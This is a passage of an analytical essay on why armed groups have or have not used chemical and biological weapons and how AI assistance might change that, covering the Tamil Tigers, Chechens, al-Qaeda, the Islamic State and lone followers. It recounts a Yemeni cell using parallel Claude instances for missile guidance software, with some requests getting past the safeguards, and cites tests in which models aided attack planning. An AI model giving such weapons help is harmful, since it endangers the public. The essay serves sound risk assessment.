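Here p is the chance of success, and G is what the group would gain from a success. The chance that people would blame the group is a, and B is the support it would lose if they did. Finally, c is what the group gives up by trying. Suppose G is 10, c is 0.5, and AI raises p from 1 to 10 percent.

| Group | B | a | Value when p = 0.01 | Value when p = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
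| No supporters to lose | 0 | any | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| Many supporters, expects blame | 40 | 0.9 | −0.76 | −3.1 |
| Many supporters, expects to escape blame | 40 | 0.1 | −0.44 | +0.1 |

Better odds of success make the attempt worthwhile for the group with no supporters to lose. They make it less attractive to the group that expects blame, because a successful attack would bring that group a gain (G) of 10 and an expected loss (aB) of 36. Whenever aB is larger than G, no increase in the chance of success or reduction in cost can make the attempt worthwhile.

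If the same group expects to escape blame, the value of the attack rises just above zero. With these numbers, the value is negative whenever the chance of blame is above 25 percent, however good the technology becomes. At a 10 percent chance of success, the value is positive only if the group puts the chance of blame below 12.5 percent. Governments can therefore strengthen restraint by being good at identifying attackers and making sure violent groups know it.

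The model leaves out conventional weapons, which are the alternative most groups have. In testimony printed in the U.S. Congress' *1998 Congressional Hearings* (1998), the bioterrorism researcher Seth Carus argued that a terrorist would choose a biological agent only if it suited his purpose better than other weapons. Suppose a bombing has a 50 percent chance of success, would bring a gain of 3 without losing any support, and costs 0.3. Its value is 1.2, so even the group with no supporters to lose would do better with the bomb. AI would have to make a biological or chemical attack better for the group than a bombing, which is harder than making it better than doing nothing.

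The formula also counts only wasted effort as the loss from a failed attempt, but the police may expose the plot, and supporters may be as disgusted by the attempt as they would have been by the attack. If a failure has a 10 percent chance of coming to light and would then reduce support by 5, the result for the group that expects to escape blame falls from +0.1 to −0.35.

Leaders also act on their own estimate of their chance of success, which may be wrong. A group that overrates its chatbot may try something it cannot do, and one that distrusts the technology may ignore real uplift. Similarly, leaders who despise their neighbours may not notice how much the group depends on them.

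### What the record of attacks shows

In Binder's count, ethnonationalists and the left wing account for 84 of the 284 attacks or attempts (30 percent). Islamists and cults, the types that Post thought least constrained, account for 97 (34 percent). Tucker was therefore wrong, taken literally, to write that groups with concrete political agendas, including social-revolutionary and nationalist-separatist groups, had historically not sought chemical or biological weapons.

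Cronin's figures for 1995 allow a rough comparison of those totals with the number of groups of each type. She counts 25 religious groups and 33 others. Binder counts 97 Islamist and cult attacks, and 86 ethnonationalist, left-wing and right-wing ones. Dividing attacks by groups gives the religious groups about one and a half times as many attacks each. This modest difference is in the direction Post would expect, but it is very uncertain, because it applies one year's list of groups to 35 years of attacks and the two sources define their categories differently. Even a reliable ratio would not show whether religious groups attacked more because they had fewer supporters to offend or because a few of them had more money and scientists.

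Post's distinction between large and small attacks fits the evidence better than Tucker's generalisation. When the Tamil Tigers used chlorine against a Sri Lankan army camp in 1990, they injured enemy soldiers, 60 of them according to Forest, and not their own community. In most of the earlier cases Zanders reviewed, attackers likewise poisoned chosen victims for an immediate purpose and did not try to start a general panic. Most attacks since then have also been small, and those in Binder's count average about two known deaths each.

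But incompetent attackers would also kill few people, and very few groups have had the ability to kill many with such a weapon, so their restraint has rarely been tested. Cronin warned that the evidence about non-state groups' interest in these weapons was often contradictory and sketchy, even for well-known organisations such as the Kurdistan Workers' Party. The idea that dependence on supporters restrains groups is plausible and fits several cases, but nobody can yet tell from the totals how many attacks it has prevented.

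### Factions and approving supporters

Supporters restrain a group through its leaders, so the restraint weakens when members stop obeying those leaders. A splinter faction may keep some of the parent movement's skills and weapons but lose most of its followers, so it has less support to lose. It may also appeal to a different audience. Bale and Ackerman describe how factions of the Chechen separatist movement, including Shamil Basayev's, became increasingly Islamist. Cronin notes that groups with international ties can draw recruits from a much wider area than traditional separatist groups, which rely on a local constituency. Supporters who live far from the fighting have less reason to fear that the group's attacks will kill people they know.

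A faction can also leave the rest of its movement to bear the consequences of its actions, since the public may blame the whole movement. In the model, an attack with a 10 percent chance of success was worth −3.1 to a movement with many supporters that expected blame. The same attack would be worth +0.14 to a faction that suffered only a tenth of the lost support. The movement's leaders would then have a strong reason to stop their own members, if they found out in time.

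Some constituencies approve of mass killing, at least when the victims are an enemy people. Bin Laden argued that all American taxpayers were legitimate targets because they were helping to finance a war against Muslims. That argument gives sympathisers a reason not to be revolted. Staub's comparison with genocide also applies, since ordinary people have often supported or joined in genocides. Following Post, Staub attributed restraint to concern for the lives of one's own society, but that concern doesn't protect people whom the society regards as outsiders.

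If a group's supporters approve of an attack, B is negative in the model, because the group gains support when people blame it. With B at −10 and a 90 percent chance of blame, an attempt with a 10 percent chance of success is worth +1.4, and the group would want to claim the attack. But even these supporters would probably object to a contagious agent.

### Fewer people who have to agree

Leaders' control over such a project has depended partly on how many people it takes. If a language model replaces some of the specialists whom disobedient members would otherwise have to recruit, fewer people are in a position to refuse or report the plan. Suppose, for illustration, that each participant independently has a one in ten chance of doing both. The chance that nobody does is about 35 percent with ten participants and 73 percent with three.

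The experiments so far suggest that AI assistance would help only some factions, because models have shown more promise as a source of advice than as a substitute for practical training. The faction most likely to benefit would therefore already have one or two trained members and some access to the organisation's money and premises. It would mainly lack the organisation's wider expertise and its leaders' consent. No experiment has tested such a group.

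Leaders would still have other means of control. Members who take materials or working space from the organisation may have to explain why, and the harsh discipline that silences moral objectors can also deter members from defying orders. These controls work best in a tightly run organisation. They are much weaker in a loose network whose followers share a cause but receive no money or instructions from its leaders, and they do not apply to someone who has never joined a group.

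## Nationalist and separatist groups

Restraint in using biological or chemical weapons requires leaders who can enforce a decision and a nearby population that would suffer from a bad one. Separatist movements usually have both. The larger movements also have money, trained people and territory, so their main obstacle is often political. In the best-known cases, their actions depended on who would be hurt and on what other weapons and bargaining tools they had.

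### The Tamil Tigers at East Kiran

The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, or Tamil Tigers, fought until 2009 for a separate state for Sri Lanka's Tamil minority. In June 1990 they besieged an army camp at East Kiran and released chlorine gas, which injured 60 soldiers by Forest's count. Bruce Hoffman, a historian of terrorism, writes in The National Interest's *Low-Tech Terrorism* that nobody died and that the attack ended because the wind changed and blew the gas back into the Tigers' own lines.

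Tucker cites Hoffman's general view that terrorist groups choose acts that reflect their aims, fit their resources and take their audience into account. The Tamil Tigers' chlorine attack at East Kiran is consistent with that view. The Tigers wanted to capture a defended camp and, on the usual account, used chlorine as a stopgap because they were short of the conventional weapons they needed. The attack also exposed no Tamil civilians to the gas.

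The attack seems to have done the Tigers little political harm. According to IDSA (2011), an Indian defence think tank, the Sri Lankan government of the time did not take the matter seriously and made no effort to publicise it abroad. The Tigers had a simple reason to give up gas, since it had worked badly and hurt their own side. They may well also have feared losing the Tamils overseas who sent them money, which is the popular explanation, but the attack had caused no great outcry to give them that fear. Hoffman points out that gas caused only 5 percent of casualties in the First World War and less than 1 percent of Iranian deaths in the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s. A group that can get artillery has little use for gas. The Tigers went on to build a small navy and a few light aircraft for bombing raids.

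Some writers think the Tigers' interest went beyond one improvised attack. *Liberation Tigers of Tamil Elam, Aum Shinrikyo*, a thesis written during the Syrian civil war, groups them with Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda as organisations that sought weapons of mass destruction. IDSA reports that the army captured a large stock of gas masks and protective suits from a Tiger camp, and that the government confirmed the group possessed chemical weapons. But a force that expected to be gassed would also buy masks, and a government at war has reasons to describe its enemy as a chemical threat. IDSA found it very difficult to verify that the Tigers had actually used chemical weapons. Small Wars Journal calls the Tigers' use of chemical weapons relatively primitive, and compares it with that of the Islamic State, which persisted with such weapons while the Tigers did not.

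### Threats without an attack

A group can also try to benefit from such a weapon without using it. In November 1995, during the first Chechen war, the separatist commander Shamil Basayev told a Russian television station where to find a package of radioactive caesium in a Moscow park. His men had not tried to spread the contents. He reportedly warned that there were more packages and that he could use them if Russia continued the war. Because the material was radiological, the episode is very little help in judging chemical or biological plans. The evidence on those plans is thin, and Cronin only lists the Chechens among groups that had reportedly shown interest in acquiring unconventional weapons.

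Basayev was willing to kill civilians. Five months earlier, his fighters had seized a hospital in the Russian town of Budyonnovsk. More than a hundred people died, and the Russian government agreed to talks. Contaminating a park would have given him much less to bargain with than holding hostages did, because concessions could not prevent harm that had already happened. The threat alone frightened Moscow, and his supporters did not have to defend a massacre.

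Threatening an attack is also much easier than carrying one out. Cronin reports that between 2000 and 2001, the year of the anthrax letters, recorded hoaxes involving unconventional weapons rose from 25 to 603 while real incidents fell from 48 to 25. Few of the hoaxers are likely to have been separatists, but the figures show how easily threats can multiply without any growth in ability. AI could increase the number of threats, because convincing technical text may be more useful to a group that only needs its enemy to believe it has a weapon than to a group that needs the weapon to work. Analysts who count such threats as attempts would overestimate how many groups are trying to build weapons.

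### The avengers of 1946

Unlike Basayev, who wanted concessions from Russia, the Jewish avengers of 1946 wanted only to kill Germans. About fifty people, most of them survivors of the ghettos, the camps and the partisan war, formed a group named Nakam, Hebrew for "revenge", under the poet Abba Kovner. Ehud Sprinzak and Idith Zertal reconstructed the case for *Toxic Terror*. Tucker explains that the book's contributors worked from primary sources and interviewed the former perpetrators where they could.

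The group first planned to kill Germans indiscriminately in several cities, on a scale that would avenge the murder of six million Jews. The plan collapsed after the British arrested Kovner at the end of 1945. In April 1946, members of the group poisoned German prisoners, many of them former SS men, in an American camp near Nuremberg. Around 2,000 prisoners fell ill, but nobody has confirmed any deaths.

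The avengers lacked the usual reasons to avoid mass killing. None of the intended victims belonged to their own community, and few survivors would have mourned them. The group also had no political demand that a massacre could undermine. It was small and acted in the name of a persecuted people, yet it was ready to poison whole cities. But its members had also suffered bereavement with few parallels, and one case is not enough to tell how much of their readiness came from that.

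The wider Jewish national movement's leaders in Palestine needed the goodwill of the Allied governments to win a state, and historians generally describe them as unwilling to back the larger plan. The avengers did not share this caution, but they looked to the movement for help, so its interests could still hinder them. A faction seeking revenge is more dangerous when it has no such movement to restrain it.

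The distance between attacker and victim matters even more when the agent is contagious. Tucker notes that early American weapons developers preferred diseases that do not spread between people, because the effects were easier to control. The Soviet Union accepted highly contagious ones for use against distant targets, believing the epidemic would not spread back to its own population. A separatist movement can seldom assume this, because it usually shares roads, markets and hospitals with the people it is fighting.

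### Weapons work in Yemen

If politics is the main obstacle for these groups, AI may help them most with weapons their supporters already accept. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes misuse of Claude models that the company had stopped since December 2025. Six of the cases concerned conventional weapons, with three in China, two in Russia and one in northern Yemen.

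The Yemeni cell was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. Its members used Claude instead of human software engineers to develop the software that steers and steadies a missile in flight. They ran several copies of the model at once, one to write code, another to do research and another to check the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all.

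The cell test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, since within hours its members asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon, though it says its view of the programme was limited. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the cell had already built simulation tools that run without Claude.

Anthropic places the cell in northern Yemen but does not say who its members were. Journalists have attributed its work to the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls the area. The National's *How Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software* (2026) does so in its headline, while AP more cautiously infers the link from the Houthis' control of the territory. Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthis' political bureau, told AP it was "unreasonable and illogical" to think they would rely on open sources for weapons. The inference is still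 plausible, because it would be hard to test-fire rockets there without the movement's knowledge. But the cell's members could have been contractors, or enthusiasts hoping to sell their work.

The Houthis are not separatists, and their ideology is partly religious, but they have a large population to answer to. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Assessing the Houthi War Effort Since October 2023* reports that the population under their control grew from two or three million at the start of 2014 to between 20 and 24 million by 2023, and that their overriding concern after 2018 was to keep their regime secure. The National cites an estimate that they have 350,000 troops. A movement that large could probably find some chemists, but if the cell was theirs, they had it work on missiles.

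That choice makes sense because a chemical weapon would give the Houthis' enemies a reason to unite against them, while a home-made missile would add to an arsenal they already use openly and boast about. AP reports that the Houthis have Iranian-made missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres, about the range the cell was aiming for. Trevor Ball, a weapons analyst at Armament Research Services, told AP that they were probably trying to rely less on Iranian shipments.

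Even so, the case is weak evidence that organised groups prefer conventional weapons. Anthropic chose its examples because they were notable and new, and it can see only what people do with its own models. It had also blocked dangerous biology for some time, but only recently launched filters aimed at explosives and weapons development. A group that wanted biological help may have been turned away early, or used another company's model. Anthropic's report includes five biological cases, but they involved working scientists, and the company does not claim that any of them meant harm.

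In this case, a well-resourced group appears to have spent months trying to use a language model in place of specialists, a possibility that had been mostly conjecture. But the work was software, which a model can write and test on a computer, and Anthropic notes that the people in its weapons-development cases already had hardware expertise and access to the hardware. Ball thought the Houthis were nowhere near able to produce hypersonic missiles, whatever Claude told them. Software is an even smaller part of a chemical or biological project, so replacing specialists with a model should help less there.

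### When such groups deserve more weight

Evaluators assessing the risk of AI-assisted attacks can usually assign nationalist groups a low level of concern for contagious agents and a somewhat higher level for small chemical attacks, though some circumstances warrant more concern.

Analysts most readily mention defeat as a reason a group might turn to chemical or biological weapons, on the theory that a group about to lose everything has no reason left for restraint. The Tamil Tigers' defeat in 2009 tests that theory. The Sri Lankan army drove them onto a narrow strip of coast and destroyed them. They had used chlorine before and had almost nothing left to protect, yet two years later IDSA could point only to occasional media reports of chemical attacks. Large numbers of Tamil civilians were trapped on the same strip, so gas would have endangered the people the Tigers claimed to be fighting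 for. Desperation is probably more dangerous when a group can reach the enemy's population and its own people are somewhere else. A temporary shortage of weapons may also matter more than final defeat, since the Tigers turned to chlorine when they were short of weapons, nearly nineteen years before they were destroyed.

A movement whose neighbours have turned against it, or whose leaders have fled abroad, has less support left to lose by carrying out a biological or chemical attack, but it has usually also lost money, premises and recruits. As with a splinter faction, AI advice would matter most if the movement had kept its funds and a few trained members.

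A state sponsor can provide trained people, materials and a safe place to work, which a chatbot cannot. Analysts should therefore rate a sponsored group as more capable, but credit a smaller share of that capability to AI. The sponsor may also restrain the group, because other governments could retaliate against the sponsor for the group's attacks. If Ball is right that the Yemeni cell wanted to depend less on Iran, AI could weaken that restraint by helping groups make what a sponsor might refuse to send. State collapse is a separate danger. The thesis on the Tigers, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda warned that the war in Syria, which had its own chemical arsenal, might let terrorist groups get around obstacles that had stopped others.

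The clearest warning sign would be a group using chemical weapons on a battlefield where it already controls territory. Small Wars Journal observes that even Aum Shinrikyo, despite its wealth, found chemical weapons hard to use effectively in peacetime. A force that holds territory has no police to hide from, and its victims can be enemy soldiers, whom its supporters are least likely to pity. Repeated use would also show that the leaders accept the weapon and that their followers tolerate it. The political obstacle would then be gone, at least for that weapon and those victims, and better technical help could lead fairly directly to more harm. Battlefield chemical use would be a much poorer guide to whether the same leaders would release a contagious disease.

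## Jihadist organisations and their followers

Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State do not fit well with Post's expectation that religious groups would feel little restraint because they answer only to God and need not worry about offending the public. Both claim divine sanction, but they also claim to defend the ummah, the worldwide community of Muslims, and they need some of its members to send money, join or keep quiet.

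Al-Qaeda's leaders have worried about this audience. In a July 2005 letter published by American intelligence, Osama bin Laden's deputy Ayman al-Zawahiri told the head of al-Qaeda in Iraq that popular support was his strongest weapon, and warned that filmed beheadings and attacks on Shia mosques put it at risk. The Iraqi branch called the letter a forgery and did not change its conduct.

A jihadist group can also narrow the community whose approval it needs through takfir, the practice of declaring that other Muslims have left the faith. In the group's view, this makes it permissible to kill them. Reuven Paz, an Israeli scholar of Islamist movements, describes Algerian groups that declared takfir on whole secular Muslim societies and massacred Muslims at home (*Global Jihad and WMD*, Hudson Institute, c. 2005). Two organisations can therefore appeal to the same scripture and still disagree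 about whose deaths would lose them support.

### Al-Fahd's ruling

On 21 May 2003 Nasir al-Fahd, a militant Saudi cleric, issued what Paz calls the first fatwa, or religious ruling, on weapons of mass destruction. Replying to an anonymous question, al-Fahd ruled that Muslims may use such weapons if they cannot defeat the unbelievers any other way, even if the weapons kill all the unbelievers.

Al-Fahd offered two kinds of argument, which Jihadica's *Nasir al-Fahd's Ruling on WMD* summarises. He argued from retaliation that Muslims could kill ten million of the enemy because, he claimed, the enemy had killed ten million Muslims. He also argued from precedent. Traditions about the Prophet permit some weapons that kill indiscriminately, such as the catapult, and al-Fahd inferred that Muslims could use their modern equivalents even against an enemy who had not used them first. Jihadica points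 out that the retaliation argument is supposed to let Muslims answer a weapon with the same weapon, but weapons of mass destruction had not caused the deaths al-Fahd cited.

Al-Fahd also replied to three objections he expected from other Muslims. The first was that Islam forbids killing women and children, and he answered that it is allowed when attackers cannot separate them from the men. The second was that Muslims must not do evil, and he answered that they may do it to prevent a greater evil. The third was that such weapons would kill Muslims too, and he answered that this risk must not delay a necessary jihad, particularly if the enemy is using Muslims as human shields.

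The argument about human shields suits a bomb or a gas attack better than an epidemic, because it concerns Muslims who are near the enemy when the attack happens. A contagious disease could kill Muslims months later in countries that had nothing to do with the fighting, many of them with weak hospitals. Al-Fahd's general principle of necessity might still cover those deaths, but a jihadist leader would find them much harder to explain to his supporters.

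Other jihadists mostly did not respond to the ruling. Paz followed their websites and forums and found no dispute over it and hardly any discussion of such weapons. Their military manuals rarely mentioned the weapons either. He reports that some specialists attributed this silence to fear of the consequences for the whole Muslim world, a fear that scholars and most ordinary extremists seemed to share. Paz also thought the movement's admiration for martyrdom played a part, because a suicide attack displays the attacker's courage and needs no technical training.

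Sayyid Imam, a founder of the jihadist movement's legal thought and the best-known jihadist critic of al-Qaeda, objected to its killing in general and not to a particular weapon. In 2007 he published a document from an Egyptian prison that condemned the killing of civilians and attacks that bring ruin on Muslims. His standing gave his opinion weight. Kamolnick (2013), in *Al Qaeda's Sharia Crisis*, quotes a former member of Egyptian Islamic Jihad as saying that nobody could add a word after him, "not even Al-Zawahiri himself". Al-Zawahiri nevertheless wrote a book in reply, and al-Qaeda's defenders could say that Imam had written what his jailers wanted.

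Abu Musab al-Suri, a senior jihadist figure and former al-Qaeda trainer, criticised bin Laden in December 2004 for not having used weapons of mass destruction on September 11. He is best known for urging small groups to fight independently, but he reserved these weapons for well-funded elite squads whose commanders understood the movement's strategy. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy After the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan*, al-Suri, like al-Fahd, justified their use as a necessity, while al-Qaeda's core justified it mainly as retaliation.

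Al-Fahd's ruling is weak evidence that al-Qaeda intended to use such weapons, although Anne Stenersen, a Norwegian historian of the network, notes that writers often use it to illustrate a clear intention. Al-Fahd did not command al-Qaeda, and the Saudi authorities arrested him the month after he published the ruling. It matters more because a follower who reads it online can treat it as permission, without a leader's approval. According to Jihadica, jihadists often cite it to justify killing civilians by any means.

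### Al-Qaeda and the cancelled plot

Al-Qaeda's leaders explored these weapons while they had a refuge in Afghanistan. Paz describes a secret effort by a small group of operatives, most of whom could make only crude devices. Peter Bergen, an American journalist and terrorism analyst, recounts in a September 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center that bin Laden also met a Pakistani nuclear scientist and claimed to have material for a bomb. Bergen thinks this claim was almost certainly false. In November 2001, he writes, bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent and might use them if America used such weapons first.

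Specialists disagreed about what kept al-Qaeda from carrying out chemical or biological attacks after it lost Afghanistan. A confidential report by a United Nations panel in January 2004, which Paz quotes, concluded that only technical difficulties were stopping it. Paz doubted that, because he found so little interest in such attacks in its supporters' writing. But he relied on published jihadist writing, which would not have revealed a secret programme.

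Al-Qaeda's reason for dropping its plot against the New York subway could help to settle the matter, but it is not known. The journalist Ron Suskind reported in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that a cell had prepared a chemical attack and that al-Zawahiri called it off early in 2003, a few weeks before the planned date. George Tenet, the CIA director at the time, later gave a similar account and said that al-Zawahiri had something better in mind.

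Tenet's version suggests that the motive was ambition, since after September 11 an attack that killed a few dozen people might have looked like a decline. Al-Zawahiri may also have doubted that the weapon would work, or feared the retaliation and the revulsion among Muslims if it did. The plot may never have been as advanced as American officials believed, because the public account rests on what former officials said about secret intelligence.

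Whether AI assistance could have changed al-Zawahiri's decision to stop the attack depends on his reason. If he wanted a deadlier attack or distrusted the weapon, technical help that made success more likely could have changed his mind. If he feared the consequences, a better weapon would only have made him more cautious. Tenet's remark supports the view that al-Zawahiri wanted a deadlier attack, but it is a second-hand report of one sentence, and al-Zawahiri may not have given his real reason. The case is therefore better evidence that al-Qaeda's leaders could stop a cell than of what they wanted.

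Paz expected this control to weaken. He warned that the war in Iraq was producing a new generation of fighters who might not defer to Saudi clerics and might have fewer reservations about these weapons. Within two years al-Qaeda in Iraq was setting off bombs that also released chlorine. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's work against the bombers, told Bergen that the victims died from the blasts, not the chlorine.

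### The Islamic State's chemical attacks

The Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, pursued chemical weapons further than any other jihadist organisation. After it captured Mosul in June 2014, it took over the city's university and put scientists to work there on chemical weapons. UNITAD, the United Nations team that gathered evidence of the group's crimes in Iraq, found in *ISIL (Da'esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq* that the programme developed at least eight toxic substances, tested some of them on prisoners and turned two into weapons.

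The attack UNITAD studied most closely took place on 8 March 2016 at Taza Khurmatu, a small town of Shia Turkmen south of Kirkuk. The Islamic State fired at least 27 rockets containing sulphur mustard, a blistering agent. Two children died and thousands of residents sought treatment. UNITAD found reasonable grounds to believe that the attackers had genocidal intent towards the Shia Turkmen. It also found that the group's most senior leaders authorised chemical attacks and paid rewards to the units that carried them out.

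Counts of the other attacks vary. UNITAD says the group may have used chemical weapons at least 12 more times in Iraq, and that the authorities may have stopped four attempts in Baghdad. *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*, a UN News report of UNITAD's briefing, gives at least 13 attacks without the "may have". Bergen writes of dozens of uses of chlorine alone, but includes Syria. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), UNITAD had earlier identified more than 3,000 victims. Most must have survived, given how few deaths have been recorded.

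The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which polices the international ban, concluded in February 2024 that the Islamic State had used sulphur mustard at Marea, Syria, in September 2015. MP-IDSA's *OPCW Probe Implicates ISIL in 2015 Chemical Attack on Syria* (2024) notes that this was the first time the organisation had attributed a chemical attack in Syria to a non-state actor.

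The attack on Marea complicates any simple account of restraint. The Islamic State's supporters already regarded Shia Turkmen as enemies, but Marea was a mainly Sunni town held by rival rebels. The group was willing to gas fellow Sunnis once it had classed them as apostates. The group's worldwide constituency therefore protected very few people, because the group decided who belonged to it.

The Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and at one point taxed a population larger than New York's. Bergen stresses how little it achieved with those resources, noting that its weapons were crude and its mustard gas was weaker than the kind armies used in the First World War. But it was fighting several armies while under an American-led bombing campaign, so its results probably understate what an organisation of that size could do in peacetime.

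When the Islamic State was losing its territory, Ackerman and Jacome thought that desperation and revenge might drive it to make a final attempt to use weapons of mass destruction. No such attack followed, and recorded events of all kinds became rarer after 2017. Like the Tamil Tigers, the Islamic State used chemicals while it was fighting on a front line and did not escalate when it was defeated.

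### Disease and COVID-19

Neither organisation is known to have used a contagious agent. Al-Qaeda's biological work before 2001 centred on anthrax, which does not spread between people. None of the eight substances that UNITAD lists for the Islamic State is a living organism, and its members only explored the possibility of anthrax. Caution or convenience could explain the choice of non-contagious agents. In one known exception, *Foreign Policy* reported in 2014 that a laptop belonging to a Tunisian recruit in Syria held notes on plague and a religious justification for such weapons. Nobody has connected the notes to an official programme.

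COVID-19 showed every terrorist group what a contagious disease can do. During the pandemic, the IACSP Journal's *German Ricin Bomb Plot Conviction Highlights Non-Conventional Terror Threats* reported that officials worried some groups would try to copy it. The Islamic State's newsletter, *al-Naba*, described the disease as God's punishment for unbelievers, but in March 2020 it also told followers to wash their hands and stay away from places with outbreaks. This advice suggests that the organisation did not see the epidemic mainly as a weapon.

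The incident record supports the same conclusion, since START's database shows no attack or attempt with a disease-causing agent in the pandemic years. The database would not capture private discussions, so it shows only that the pandemic produced no visible rise in interest. But if millions of widely reported deaths did not prompt any detected attempt, a chatbot that can explain virology seems unlikely to create the desire for such an attack by itself.

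### Bergen's scepticism and his own reply

Bergen's article is mainly a history of false alarms. The United States went to war in 2003 partly over weapons that Iraq did not have, and the war brought former officials of Saddam Hussein's regime together with the jihadists who later used chlorine. In the two decades after September 11, terrorists' chemical weapons killed few people. Omar Mateen shot dead 49 people in Orlando, around ten times as many as Bruce Ivins killed with anthrax. Bergen concludes that true weapons of mass destruction were too hard for terrorists to build.

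He then argues that AI and synthetic biology could lower those barriers, and this reply to his own argument has drawn more attention than anyone else's. Terrorists are often well educated. He and Swati Pandey studied 79 men behind five major attacks and found that all the masterminds had degrees. Terrorists also adopt new technology, and former members of Boko Haram have described using AI to plan attacks and design explosives. He cites tests by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism in which about a third of 27 AI models gave real assistance with a mass-casualty attack. In August 2026, Stanford scientists announced 16 new viruses that an AI program had designed.

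Bergen's history is more convincing than his forecast. The graduates in his sample had most often studied engineering, which is little preparation for virology. The Stanford viruses infect bacteria, and specialists made them in a well-equipped laboratory. Tests of what models write cannot measure whether a reader could act on it, and most of the novices in Hong's trial failed at that step. Bergen also says the warnings feel more credible because they come from AI executives instead of politicians, but executives have an interest in describing their products as powerful.

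Bergen's examples also limit how far his conclusion applies. Aum Shinrikyo and the Islamic State had scientists, money and premises, and they still fell far short of mass destruction. Better explanations from AI would have solved only some of the problems such organisations face. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, whom Bergen cites, note that terrorists usually prefer accessible and reliable technology, and that most of them already have guns, vehicles and explosives. Bergen's forecast applies better to people who share an organisation's ideas but have none of its resources.

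### Followers in Cologne and Gujarat

On 12 June 2018 German police raided a flat in Cologne and arrested Sief Allah H., a Tunisian Islamic State sympathiser who had made ricin, and his wife Yasmin, a German convert to Islam. Florian Flade, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center, described him as the first jihadist in the West to succeed in making the toxin, and credited electronic surveillance with uncovering the plot. A court sentenced Sief Allah H. to ten years in prison.

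*Foiled Ricin Plot Raises Specter of 'More Sophisticated' IS-inspired Attacks* (Jokinen, 2018) treats the plot as inspired by the Islamic State. Sief Allah H. may have had contact with the organisation's members online, but he worked at home and did not need a commander's permission. Al-Zawahiri reportedly stopped the New York cell, but the Islamic State's leaders could not have stopped Sief Allah H. in the same way.

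A state interior minister said the plot could have become the biggest terrorist attack Europe had seen, and the judge estimated that the couple had obtained enough toxin to kill almost 13,500 people, according to the IACSP Journal. Such estimates divide the quantity of toxin by the lethal dose, which assumes that every dose reaches a victim. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites a count by the Indian think tank MP-IDSA of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties.

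The Gujarat case looks similar but involved more outside direction. On 7 November 2025, anti-terrorism police in the Indian state acted on a tip-off and arrested Ahmed Mohiuddin Saiyed, a doctor from Hyderabad who had trained in China. They arrested two other men soon afterwards. News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026) reported that India's National Investigation Agency charged all three in May 2026. The agency alleges that they planned a mass ricin poisoning under the guidance of foreign handlers linked to the Islamic State.

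These are allegations, and the accounts do not fully agree. The Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case* quotes the agency as saying the doctor had turned his home into a secret laboratory and his handler had promised to make him the Islamic State's leader in South Asia. Shortly after the arrests, however, a source close to the investigation told ThePrint (*Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*) that the doctor had not finished making the toxin and that nobody yet knew how he meant to use it. The police said the doctor and the other two did not know each other, which suggests that any coordination came from the handlers.

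If the charges are true, Saiyed was somewhere between a member of an organised programme and a follower acting alone. His handlers seem to have offered weapons, money, other recruits and a promise of status, but nothing public suggests that they gave him a laboratory or a trained colleague. They could presumably have told him to stop, but they were abroad and would not have faced the consequences in India.

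Alexe adds that Saiyed used search engines and at least one AI chatbot for research. Her source is an assessment by a private company, Indago Technologies, and the claim does not appear in the agency's published statement or the police accounts. Even if it is correct, nobody has shown that the chatbot gave him anything he could not have found with the search engines.

### Which of them gains more

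Relative to what each could do without it, AI probably helps followers more than organisations. An organisation with its own scientists and territory can already get expert advice, and its leaders may refuse to use what the experts make. A follower has no expert to ask, and often no leader who can forbid an attack. He can take religious permission from a ruling like al-Fahd's, and if he expects to die or go to prison, he has little reason to worry about losing support.

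Sief Allah H. produced his toxin in Cologne more than four years before ChatGPT existed, so AI was not necessary for a plot at that level. For similar plots, AI may mainly save time or encourage people who would otherwise have given up. A follower who wanted to carry out a more ambitious attack would still need practical skill and materials, even with AI.

Organisations could still cause more harm than followers from a smaller gain in capability. The Islamic State wounded thousands of people with crude weapons, and a group with similar territory and leaders as willing to use such weapons could take advantage of any improvement. No jihadist group today has a base comparable to Mosul in 2015, so evaluators should give more weight to followers for now, chiefly for small attacks with toxins or chemicals, and watch for any group regaining territory.

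Followers directed by handlers abroad, like the men charged in Gujarat, may deserve the most attention. These handlers can supply money and encouragement but seldom technical supervision, and a language model could provide some of that. Using one would not hide the rest of the plot from the police. In Gujarat they had a tip-off, and the contacts on the doctor's phone led them to the other two men.

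## Apocalyptic groups

Supporters can restrain a violent group only if the group expects to need them after an attack. A group that believes the world is about to end may not expect to. It may think that outsiders are doomed anyway, so their disgust doesn't matter, and it may see a police crackdown as the fulfilment of a prophecy of persecution. In the earlier model of a group's decision, B, the support the group would lose if people blamed it for the attack, falls close to zero. Some groups also teach that death benefits the victims, which weakens the moral objection to killing them.

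Very few apocalyptic groups draw that conclusion. Most expect God or some cosmic process to end the world, which leaves believers with little to do except repent, warn others and prepare. The Millerites, American Protestants who expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, waited for him, and some founded new churches after he did not appear. When such a group does turn deadly, it is often its own members who die. Thirty-nine members of Heaven's Gate killed themselves in California in 1997. In 2023 Kenyan police began exhuming the bodies of more than 400 followers of a preacher who, according to prosecutors, had told them to starve themselves in order to meet Jesus.

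A group needs a further belief before it will attack strangers on a large scale, for instance that its members must help bring about the end of the world or punish people who reject the truth. Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known group that held such beliefs and built a serious weapons programme, though it had neither when it was founded.

### How Aum Shinrikyo turned to killing

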